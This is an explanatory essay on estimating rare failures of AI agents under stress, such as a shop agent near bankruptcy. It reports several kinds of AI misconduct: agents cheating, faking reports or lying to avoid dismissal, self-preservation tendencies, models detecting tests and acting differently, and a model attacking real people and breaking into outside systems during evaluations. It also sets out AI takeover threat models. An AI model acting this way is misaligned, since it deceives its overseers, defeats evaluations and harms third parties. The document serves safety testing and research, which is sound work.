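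Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequences of events that lead to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on prototypes of an aircraft collision-avoidance system to find the most probable ways two aircraft could nearly collide. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances at each step, such as another aircraft's manoeuvres. It receives a higher reward for reaching a failure and for doing so through likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) explains that if a run ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed the failure, so that it can learn from runs that came close to one.

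In the shop, the disturbances would be late payments, price rises and refunds, each with a probability estimated from real trading. The search might find that the agent cheats at $180, a level that would seem comfortable from the sweep alone, when the shop has to pay a large refund the day before a bill is due. The miss distance is harder to define for cheating than for aircraft. One option is to use the probability the model assigns to the harmful action, if the tester can read it. Lee and colleagues also describe a version that looks for failures that occur in a new system but not in an older one, which would suit an assessor deciding whether to approve an update.

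A search that finds no failures doesn't show that the agent is safe, since it examines only some of the possibilities. Any failures it does find need to be retested in fresh runs. If the agent behaves partly at random, the worst case among thousands will look worse than it is, because the search selects cases in which the agent happened to fail. The failure rate in the search also doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail in use, because the search looks for failures on purpose.

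### Agents that recognise a test

All of these measurements assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in a real shop, but recent models often suspect that they are in a test. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI report published in December, found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (also reported in 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

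An agent may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of them. The comparable figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

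A sweep can understate a change in behaviour because the agent may become more likely to suspect a test as its balance falls. A shop with $20, a broken business and a convenient way to cheat looks more like a test than a shop with $500. Suppose an agent at $50 cheats half the time when it believes the shop is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80% of runs at that balance, the measured rate of cheating will be 10%, and a steep switch will look like a slight rise. The assessor should therefore record signs of suspicion at every balance. Suspicious runs can then be compared with unsuspicious ones, but if the agent suspects a test in 96% of runs, only about two runs in 50 will be unsuspicious. An agent can also be aware of a test without writing anything about it.

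Deliberately changing the agent's belief about whether the shop is real is more informative. At a fixed balance, the tester can tell the agent in some runs that the shop is a simulation, say nothing in others, and make the surroundings more or less realistic in the rest. If the rate of harmful behaviour hardly changes, recognising the simulation probably has little effect on this agent. If it changes a lot, the assessor has at least learned that the sweep's figures depend on what the agent believes.

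When an agent may have recognised a test, misconduct is much stronger evidence than good conduct. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

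Realistic scenarios give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, which resembles work that such models really do. For a shop agent, the tester could copy a real deployment, including its suppliers, messages and untidy accounts, and change only the balance. Scenarios written to be as dramatic as possible may add clues. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), a program rewrites each story until its conflict is sharp enough, which could make the story easier to recognise as a test. But even a realistic near-bankruptcy is unusual, and a model that suspects a test in nearly every case may not need a clue. After testing models' willingness to undermine safety research, UK AISI said it could not rule out that awareness of being evaluated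 had changed the results.

Records from deployment avoid the artificial setting of a test and can show behaviour that tests miss. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after the initial review, when Anthropic's staff were using it under monitoring. The assessor can also use records to check the test results at the end of the sweep where the agent is far from its constraint. If the agent makes false charges in 2% of test runs at $500 but in 6% of comparable periods in the real shop, the test underestimates how often it makes them.

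If the real balance has never fallen below $150, the records contain nothing about the range from $120 to $80 in which the example agent changed. They also don't show what the agent would have done with more money or a milder threat, and a search through them can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases of models breaking into outside systems but missed a set that contained a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four cases, the evaluators had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the real internet.

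## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A test that starts an agent near bankruptcy or shutdown measures how often it misbehaves there, but an operator also needs to know how many failures to expect in ordinary use. Suppose an agent is under this stress on one day in 1,000, and misbehaves on 40% of those days and never on others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.4, or 4 failures per 10,000 days. An assessor who watches it for 1,000 days of ordinary use will see no failure about 67% of the time, and about 37% of the time the agent won't face any stress during the test.

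### What a clean record shows

By the rule of three, after n independent runs without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 days without a failure, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, more than seven times the true rate in the example. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days without a failure. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, uses the rule to plan its sample size and needs a few hundred runs per condition to claim that an agent causes damage less than 1% of the time. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system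 that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure at that rate would take an average of 114 years to appear.

The bound is also a poor way to compare agents. An agent with no failures in 100 runs has a bound of 3%, while one with 10 failures in 1,000 runs has an upper limit of about 1.8%, although the first agent may be safer. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more common than they are.

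The runs must also be independent. Running each of 20 scenarios 50 times gives 1,000 runs, but if the scenario largely determines what the agent does, the assessor has only about 20 independent observations and a bound near 14%. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of how safely agents use tools, acknowledges that its pooled tests understate the margins of error. With only one run kept per configuration, 13 of its 16 significant differences remained significant.

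Repeated attempts can also make the rule unreliable. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 runs without a failure. If the tester discards each batch that contains a failure and runs another, up to ten batches in total, the chance of getting a clean batch rises to about 40%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The bound applies to the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure not yet seen, which is the relevant risk once developers have fixed the known ones. The basic method requires test tasks drawn independently from the same mix as real use. An extension allows a different mix if the tester knows how it differs, so someone who tests mostly low balances still has to know how common they are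 in real use.

The chance of a harm that takes several steps depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that start an agent from a prepared state before each step. If the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, testers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing all four within 169 further attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps its progress, the same limit holds for only 10 further attempts.

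### Estimating stress and harm separately

An assessor can avoid waiting for stress by splitting the estimate in two:

failure rate = P(stress) × P(harm given stress) + P(no stress) × P(harm given no stress)

The second product is zero in the example, but it can easily be the larger of the two. An agent that misbehaved on 1 in 1,000 calm days would cause about 2.5 times as many failures on those days as under stress.

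The assessor measures how often the agent causes harm under stress by placing it near its floor, as in the shop test. If it misbehaves in 20 of 50 runs, the 95% interval for the rate is 28% to 54%. The probability of stress must come from business records or a simulation of the business. If 1,000 days of records contain one day of stress, the true frequency could be from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, even if such days occur independently. Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives a failure rate between 7 in a million and 3 in 1,000. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the frequency of stress, which is hard to estimate more precisely because, although the assessor can easily run another 50 tests, another day of stress may take years to occur.

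A single event can also change an estimate based on records. Bank Underground's *Possible pitfalls of a 1-in-X approach to financial stability* (2020) gives the example of 109 fatal terrorist attacks in the US in the 31 years to August 2001. The 95th percentile was three deaths per attack. Adding one more month, which included 9/11, raised it to 13 deaths, still a tiny fraction of the number who died that day.

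The estimate multiplies how often the agent is under stress by how often it fails under stress, and both parts must use the same definition of stress. If the assessor tests the agent with a balance of $50 but counts every day below $120 in the records, the estimate will be too high for an agent that behaves worse at $50 than at $110. The assessor can avoid this by dividing the range into bands, multiplying the two parts within each band and adding the results. Records from a previous agent or a human manager may also be a poor guide to how often the new agent will be under stress, because an agent that sets bad prices runs short of money more often.

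### Making stress common in a simulation

Simulation can produce more days of stress than any set of records, but simulating a rare event faithfully is slow. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both speed it up.

Suppose the shop is under stress only if three large customers all pay late, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The probability of stress is then 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The agent again misbehaves 40% of the time when the shop is under stress.

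Importance sampling changes the odds and then corrects for the change:

1. The assessor raises the chance of a late payment in the simulation from 10% to 50%. All three customers now pay late in 12.5% of runs.
2. In 1,000 runs, the agent faces stress about 125 times and misbehaves in about 50 of them.
3. Each of those 50 runs gets a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. Here the weight is (0.1/0.5)³, or 0.008.
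4. The assessor adds the weights and divides by the number of runs. The result is 50 × 0.008 / 1,000 = 0.0004.

The standard error of this estimate is about 14% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 130,000 runs to be as precise.

Multilevel splitting keeps the true odds but devotes more of the simulation to runs that are approaching failure. The assessor simulates 1,000 runs up to the first payment, which is late in about 100. The other 900 can no longer reach stress, so the assessor drops them, makes ten copies of each remaining run and continues to the second payment. The failure rate is the product of the shares in the last column.

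| Stage | Runs simulated | Runs in which it happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment is late | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Second payment is late | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Third payment is late | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Agent misbehaves | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The product is again 0.0004. The assessor has simulated 3,000 payments, the same number as in 1,000 complete runs, but those complete runs would contain only 0.4 failures on average. In a more realistic shop, the stages could be balances of $200, $150 and $120. The simulator must be able to save and copy everything that affects later events, including the agent's conversation.

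Copying the whole state matters because the stages may share a cause. Suppose all three customers use the same bank, and their payments are late only when it has an outage. Each payment is still late 10% of the time, but all three are now late together just as often, which makes stress 100 times as common. If the simulator includes the outage, splitting will show that every run with a first late payment also has a second. Testing each payment in a fresh simulation and multiplying the results would miss this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example, in which one hidden variable determines the outcome of every attempt, to show that average success rates cannot simply be multiplied.

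Importance sampling has a different weakness. It can miss causes of failure whose odds the assessor didn't raise. Suppose a large refund, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, also puts the shop under stress. The true failure rate is then about 8 in 10,000. If the assessor raises only the odds of late payments, 37% of simulations with 1,000 runs will contain no refund. The estimates from those simulations will be near 4 in 10,000, with a small standard error that doesn't reveal the mistake. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns of this kind of dangerous underestimate when testers apply such methods to systems they can't see inside.

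In the shop, the assessor changed the odds of outside events, which requires no access to the model. Researchers have also applied both methods to the randomness in a language model's output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted the answers by how probable they were under the original model. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method needs the model's weights, which an outside assessor of a commercial agent usually lacks. The researchers tested it only on single answers, not on agents that act over many steps.

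Their results also show that an estimate for one wording of a question may not hold for another. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about 1 in 7 million of giving a harmful answer to one question, but the worst of 25 innocent rewordings raised that to 1 in 700. A precise estimate for one description of a near-bankrupt shop could be just as misleading about another description of the same shop.

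*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting. A program extends many partial responses by a few words, groups them by signs of where they are heading, and copies or drops responses so that each group has about the same number. It then divides each group's total probability among its members. The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping.

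Given one prompt, a small model wrote a toxic story in about 1.2 of every 100,000 attempts. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Random grouping needed more than five times as many, and 91% of those trials gave an estimate of zero. Even with the best grouping, the typical error of a single trial was larger than the probability being estimated. A shop's balance is an obvious measure of progress towards stress, but it would be harder to find an equally good measure of progress towards a lie.

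### Extrapolating from the worst test results

These sampling methods estimate the probability of an event the assessor has already described. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts them with forecasts of when rare failures will emerge as use grows. The main forecasting method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

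A prompt that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones and colleagues call this chance its elicitation probability. The more prompts a model receives, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be, and the method predicts that increase from a small test:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
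2. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

The justification comes from extreme-value theory, which shows that the upper tails of very different distributions tend towards a few standard shapes. One of these shapes gives a straight line on this plot.

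For an agent, each prompt could describe a situation, such as a balance with a set of unpaid bills. Suppose the riskiest 1% of tested situations each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the straight line implies that it falls by a third again each time the situations become ten times rarer. One situation in 10,000 would then have at least a 0.2% chance of failure, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7%.

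Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large.

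They also forecast how likely a model was to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, including questions about avoiding shutdown, across 100,000 sets of instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when an assessor would most need a forecast.

The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues tested it only up to a thousandfold increase in scale. Each line is fitted to ten points, so one unusual prompt can shift the forecast. Angell and colleagues later estimated the individual probabilities more accurately and accurately predicted the worst cases among unseen prompts, but they extrapolated only to an unseen set a little over twice the size of their test set.

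A follow-up paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), shows that the method usually overestimates risk, which is the safer error. It also shows that the method can underestimate risk when the test set misses a rare group of situations with a high failure rate. This problem matters more for agents near bankruptcy because the stress regime is such a group.

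In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a program moves through simple grid layouts, of which about 1.5 in 1,000 are full of traps. A test set of about 100 layouts contains no trapped layout 86% of the time, but the program meets about three in real use. In an illustration with a language model told to guard a password, the fitted line predicted that the worst prompt would have about a 35% chance of extracting it, and the real figure was about 93%. Schwarzer and Niekum reduce these errors by training the model to fail more predictably, although they have shown this mainly with very small models. As a simpler precaution, an assessor can fit a separate line to situations from the stress regime. That line could forecast the worst cases within the regime, but not how often the regime occurs.

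### When many agents fail on the same day

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are spread out or clustered. Ten thousand agents with a failure rate of 4 in 10,000 agent-days will average four failures a day. If the agents fail independently, a team that can handle ten failures a day will face more than that on only about one day a year. If the agents all come under stress together, because they share a lender or a market, the same average could come from about 4,000 failures on one day in 1,000, far more than the team could handle, and none on the other 999.

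Shared stress also makes failure-free records misleading. The operator of this fleet collects 3.65 million agent-days in a year, and 69% of years contain no stress and therefore no failures. After such a year, applying the rule of three to agent-days would put the failure rate below 1 in 1.2 million, nearly 500 times lower than the true rate. The operator has observed only 365 independent days, which support an upper bound of about 0.8% on the share of days with stress.

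Weaker correlation matters too. If m agents run on the same day and the correlation between their failures is ρ, their results are worth about this many independent agent-days for estimating the average rate:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between agents is only 0.01, testing 10,000 of them gives about as much information about the failure rate as testing 99 independent agents. Using different models may not remove the correlation. Engineers have tried to make critical software safer by running several separately written versions. Butler and Finelli argue that testing cannot establish that such versions fail independently at the very low failure rates these systems require.

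### If nobody knows how often stress comes

Danielsson argues that data from calm periods cannot show how likely a crisis is. A VoxEU column adds that each crisis is largely unique, so even data from past crises are of little help in estimating how likely the next one is. This is a serious objection to multiplying a precise test result by a guess at the likelihood of a crisis.

An assessor can measure how often an agent misbehaves under stress without knowing how often stress occurs, and can then calculate the highest acceptable frequency of stress. If the agent misbehaves on at most 54% of stressed days and the operator will accept one such failure in 1,000 agent-days, stress must occur on fewer than one day in 540. A café that nearly runs out of money every month fails this condition, and its operator can see that without forecasting a financial crisis.

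The objection is also weaker for an agent's own bankruptcy, because a shop's balance is known and its daily costs and late payments leave records even in good times. The objection still fully applies when the danger comes from a market-wide collapse, which may have no precedent in the records.

The simulated stress in forced tests may not resemble real stress. The certificates in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* are valid only if the agent is no more likely to succeed at a harmful step in any real situation than in the prepared one, and the tests do not check this. An assessor can try several kinds of stress, such as late payments, a sudden refund and a threat of dismissal, and use the highest upper limit instead of the average, but a real crisis could still be worse than all of them.

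### Reporting a bound, a range or no number

What the assessor should report depends mainly on the evidence about stress. The figures below continue the earlier examples.

| Evidence | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in independent runs under the conditions in question | An upper bound, with those conditions | Below 1% for runs that start at $100, from 300 clean runs |
| Failures in forced tests, and records with several separate cases of stress | A range for the overall rate | 1 to 10 failures in 10,000 agent-days, from 20 failures in 50 tests and 10 stressed days in 10,000 |
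| Failures in forced tests, but no useful records of stress | Harm given stress and the highest acceptable frequency of stress, with no overall rate | 28–54% of stressed days, acceptable only if stress comes on fewer than one day in 540 |
| No useful records, and tests that may not resemble the real danger | No number, only a description of what could go wrong | All agents selling the same asset during a market collapse |

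The range in the second row applies only if the ten stressed days were separate events. If they were all part of one bad fortnight, the records contain only one case of stress, and the third row applies.

A report should include an estimate from importance sampling or splitting only if a second simulation, with different odds or stages, gives a similar answer. It should round an extrapolated rate to the nearest power of ten. A fleet operator also needs to know the largest number of failures likely on a single day, because an average of four a day doesn't show whether to prepare for ten or for 4,000.

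## Changing the agent or the constraint to remove the switch

An operator who finds that an agent gambles, cheats or hoards near its floor can change what the agent earns, how far ahead it looks, the rule that stops it, or its attitude to risk. Which change will help depends on why the behaviour switches.

### Penalties and rewards

A larger penalty for a harmful outcome may have no effect on an agent with limited liability. The AI assistant with 10 points and one answer left values the very detailed answer at 9 and the moderate one at 8, because a 100-point penalty can take only the 10 points it has. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points leaves both values unchanged.

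When penalties come out of the budget, a designer who trains the agent can subtract the full penalty of 100 from its score even after the conversation has ended. The detailed answer is then worth 4.5 and the moderate one 7, so the agent no longer has a reason to gamble. An operator who buys a finished language model has less control, but can at least state in the instructions that losses beyond the budget count against the agent.

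Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider a principal who can change the reward for each outcome but can't see which action produced it. They prove that the principal can still prevent harm if the agent has a safe action that shares no outcomes with the harmful action. The principal adds a bonus to every outcome of the safe action. The harmful action never earns this bonus, so the agent will choose the safe action over it if the bonus is large enough.

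The assistant can take such an action by asking the user for more detail, which always produces a neutral reaction worth 1 point. Asking beats the detailed answer's 9 points only if the bonus for a neutral reaction is more than 8.

The bonus has drawbacks. If the assistant could earn it at any balance, asking for more detail would also beat the moderate answer's usual 7, and the assistant would never answer the question. The principal therefore has to limit the bonus to low balances, which may give the assistant a reason to keep its balance low. Asking for more detail is also worth only 1 point to the user, while the detailed answer averages 4.5 even after counting the full loss. On average, the bonus benefits the user only if the true loss from the bad outcome is more than 170 points.

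The moderate answer would be better for the user, but rewarding outcomes is a poor way to obtain it. Both answers usually satisfy the user, but the detailed one does so slightly more often, so a larger reward for satisfaction favours the detailed answer. Contrary to what Jarne Ornia and colleagues say, the principal could rule out the worst outcome even if the assistant were unable to ask for more detail. It could add more than 20 points to the reward for a dissatisfied user, a result that only the moderate answer produces, but this would reward the assistant for disappointing people.

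Many operators can see what their agents do. If the principal can reward the action itself, a bonus of just over 1 point for the moderate answer is enough at a balance of 10. Before designing rewards for outcomes, an operator should check whether its logs already identify the action it wants to encourage or block.

### A longer horizon

If an agent gambles because it has little left to earn, the designer can make it count rewards further ahead. Each additional round is worth more after a safe action than after a risky one, because the agent is more likely to survive to play it. Under an approximate rule from Jarne Ornia and colleagues, the number of extra rounds needed is proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by how much the safer action raises its chance of surviving the next step.

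In the coin game, silver's higher chance of survival can offset gold's higher value if enough rounds remain. In the last round with a budget of 1, gold is worth 3.5 more than silver. Silver's chance of survival is 50 percentage points higher, and each further round is worth about 1, so each added round reduces the gap by about 0.5. Seven extra rounds should therefore close it, which matches the tie at eight rounds in the exact calculation.

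When the safer action improves survival only slightly, the agent needs a much longer horizon before it prefers that action. For the assistant with 10 points, a detailed answer is only 5 percentage points more likely to end the conversation than a request for more detail. A successful detailed answer earns 10 points at once, which would otherwise take ten requests. This frees nine rounds for moderate answers, worth 63 points in total. The extra 5% risk of losing 7 points in every remaining round outweighs that gain only when more than about 180 rounds remain. In the paper's solution, the assistant stops choosing the detailed answer when the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

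The longer horizon also makes the assistant hoard points. With 10 points, it would ask for more detail about ten times in a row, earning 1 point each time instead of 7. The coin game does not have this drawback, because silver is both the safest choice and the best on average. An operator should therefore check how much reward the agent would lose by taking the safest action before lengthening the horizon.

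A longer horizon also makes continued operation more valuable, which strengthens the motive to lie to avoid dismissal. When Lu and colleagues told three small models to put long-term benefits first, harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 17.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 4.1% to 6.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 7.8% for a distilled DeepSeek model. The instruction also said that this might mean sacrificing someone's interests, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead, but it does show that telling an agent to prioritise the long term is no substitute for changing how its results count.

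An operator who reviews results every week can simply use a rolling total, such as one over the last twelve weeks, so that no single day is the last one that matters.

### Changing the limit

An operator can also change the constraint instead of the agent. The evidence for the changes below comes from calculation, so an operator should test them on its own agent before relying on them.

The most direct change is to forbid any action whose worst loss is larger than the agent's balance. In the coin game, the agent could then choose gold only with a budget of at least 10, so it would always bear the whole loss. Silver is then best at every balance and horizon. Over three rounds, starting with a budget of 1, the principal gains 3 for certain instead of 0.25 on average. But the rule covers only losses that someone has listed, and some actions, such as making a false statement to a customer, have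 no known maximum loss.

**Gradual loss of authority.** If an agent loses everything at once when it falls to a floor, the last dollar above that floor is extremely valuable to it. For example, the agent that resells advertising space is $40 down with one deal left. Compared with the safe deal, the risky one costs the client $75 on average but gives the agent a 20% chance of avoiding replacement. If the agent values staying in operation at $1,000, that chance is worth $200 to it, so it gambles even if it counts the client's losses in full. If the agent would instead lose only its right to make large purchases by missing the target, and it values that right at $250, the chance of keeping it is worth $50, so the agent takes the safe deal.

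Reducing an agent's authority works only if the agent gives the client's losses some weight. An agent that ignores them will gamble to save $250 just as readily as $1,000. Reduced authority also keeps a failing agent in business longer and can prevent an agent from buying the stock it needs to recover.

**A reserve for winding down.** The operator can stop the agent when its money falls to a set reserve, so that there is still enough to pay suppliers, refund customers and close the business properly. The reserve should cover those costs plus the largest loss the agent can cause in one step.

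A reserve protects outsiders, but it doesn't change the agent's incentives by itself. Suppose the operator of the coin game sets aside 9 and stops the agent when its account falls to 9 or less. An agent with 10 in its account is then 1 above the floor. If its score counts only money above the floor, it faces the same game as before and still flips gold in the last round. If its score includes the reserve, gold leaves an average of 10 and silver leaves 11, so it chooses silver. The reserve also leaves money idle and causes some unnecessary closures, since the agent will reach the higher floor more often.

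**A stated fallback.** When no action meets the limit, the fallback rule can determine whether the agent holds only cash or bets everything, as in the earlier investment example. The designer should choose a rule that limits the size of the loss, or hand the decision to a person. Software outside the agent should use the bank's figures to detect when the rule applies, because an agent that expects the fallback to close its business has a reason to hide the problem. The agent's behaviour may still jump when the fallback begins, but the operator will know where and in which direction.

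**Asking for help.** An option to stop and ask a person gives the agent the separate, safe outcome that the proposition on rewards requires. The agent will use it only if it is worth more than gambling. In the last round of the coin game with a budget of 1, a request for help must earn the agent more than 4.5. If the operator treats every request as a failure and replaces the agent, asking is worth nothing and the agent flips gold. But at a comfortable balance, a credit that large would lead the agent to ask for help instead of earning 1 from silver. The operator therefore has to limit the credit to low balances and have enough staff to answer, even on days when many agents need help at once.

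### Making the agent averse to risk

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, published by the research organisation Forethought, propose training AI systems so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Their main concern is an AI that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and might try to seize control of the world. If its utility rose in proportion to its resources and it had a 50% chance of success, its developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. They recommend this utility function instead:

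u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, including expected future payments, and α sets how quickly extra money loses value to the AI. With α at 0.01 per dollar, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of about $394 to a 50% chance of any sum, however large. Developers could therefore buy its cooperation cheaply if it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

An agent with this utility function also accepts the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million. This prevents a switch near the floor only if the bets themselves stay the same. Limited liability changes them, because an agent with $1 left can lose only $1 on a bet that would otherwise lose it $10.

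The effect on the coin game is therefore small. With α at 0.01 and $1 left in the last round, the agent values gold at $4.35, compared with $4.50 for an agent that maximises its average. It still gambles, and the balance at which it switches to silver falls only from $8 to about $7.26. To make it choose silver at $1, α would have to be about 0.33. An agent with that α would take $2.10 for certain over a 50% chance of any sum, however large, so it would be useless for most business decisions.

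Thornley and MacAskill warn against too much risk aversion, because it makes small, near-certain thefts attractive. An agent choosing between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10 cooperates if α is 0.01 but steals if α is 0.1. They also acknowledge that a risk-averse AI might disobey instructions that slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. An agent that regarded bankruptcy as the catastrophe might refuse to pay a bill that was due.

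Risk aversion also does not help when the safe action leads to certain failure. The advertising agent that will lose its position anyway gives up nothing by gambling, however risk-averse it is. The payments in the proposal may help more, because they give the agent something to lose beyond its budget. In the last round of the coin game, even a risk-neutral agent with $1 left will choose silver if it would lose a payment of more than $7 by going bankrupt. This assumes that the agent wants the payment and believes it will come. But the proposal concerns the AI's own resources, and Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying it in ways that make it take more risk with its employer's money, so an agent trained this way would not automatically be careful with a shop's balance.

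*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) tested one way to instil this attitude in four open models. The researchers wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". They then trained each model to behave like a copy of itself that had such a description in its prompt.

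The two Gemma models nearly matched the prompted copies on the main tests, while the two Qwen models improved much less. But when the test format changed, the best Qwen models chose the intended action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. When the researchers removed the list of options and asked for a free allocation, those directly trained models often put the whole budget into the gamble. The larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question close to the point of indifference.

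As a side effect, the preference for short-term reward rose in all four models. This matters more for agents near a floor, because it could undo the benefit of a longer horizon. A measure of survival instinct rose in some models and fell in others.

The study also does little to test behaviour near bankruptcy. In one question, a model has $70,000 and must choose between a gamble with a 14% chance of losing it all and one with a 22% chance. The intended answer is the 14% gamble, and it would be the same if the model had $7 million, so the test rewards a model for ignoring how close it is to zero.

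Without such training, newer models tend to value gambles close to their average payoff. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) asked models to choose between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 tokens and GPT-5.6 as worth about 9.5, which the test counts as risk-neutral. Some recent models also paid little attention to legal or moral details in the scenarios. A risk-neutral model with limited liability has the same incentives as the agent in the coin game, so its consistency makes it easier to predict but no safer near the floor. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, often refused to choose. The study used only even-odds gambles, and the researchers caution that answers to lotteries may not predict what agents do.

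### Warnings and steering

Telling an agent to behave is easy, but the evidence that it works is weak. When Lu and colleagues warned their financial managers that unfair conduct would also lead to dismissal, 10 of 20 runs contained a faked report, compared with at least 14 of 20 without the warning. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The warning has the same weakness as a larger penalty. If an agent expects to be dismissed for an honest report, the threat of dismissal for a false one gives it nothing more to lose. If the operator takes the figures directly from the bank, the agent cannot fake them, whatever it expects.

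Lu and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity. They compared the activity behind answers that showed self-preservation with the activity behind answers that didn't, and called the difference a persona vector. Subtracting a multiple of this vector while a model writes should weaken self-preservation, and adding one should strengthen it. The table gives the share of harmful choices in three small models.

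| Model | Vector subtracted, strength 4 | No change | Vector added, strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |

The method had a large effect on only one model. Strong settings can also damage a model's output. With the vector added at strength 4, more than 60% of Qwen3-8B's answers repeated themselves endlessly. Lu and colleagues give such figures only for added vectors, so broken answers could also explain part of the fall in harmful choices at the other extreme. The method requires access to the model's internals. The tests used written dilemmas with two options, so before using the method on a shop agent, an operator would need to check that the agent still manages its money sensibly.

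### Not telling the agent about dismissal

An agent can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about, so an operator could leave the threat of dismissal out of the instructions. Lu and colleagues did not run their financial manager without the threat, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Omitting the threat also won't remove a response the agent learned in training.

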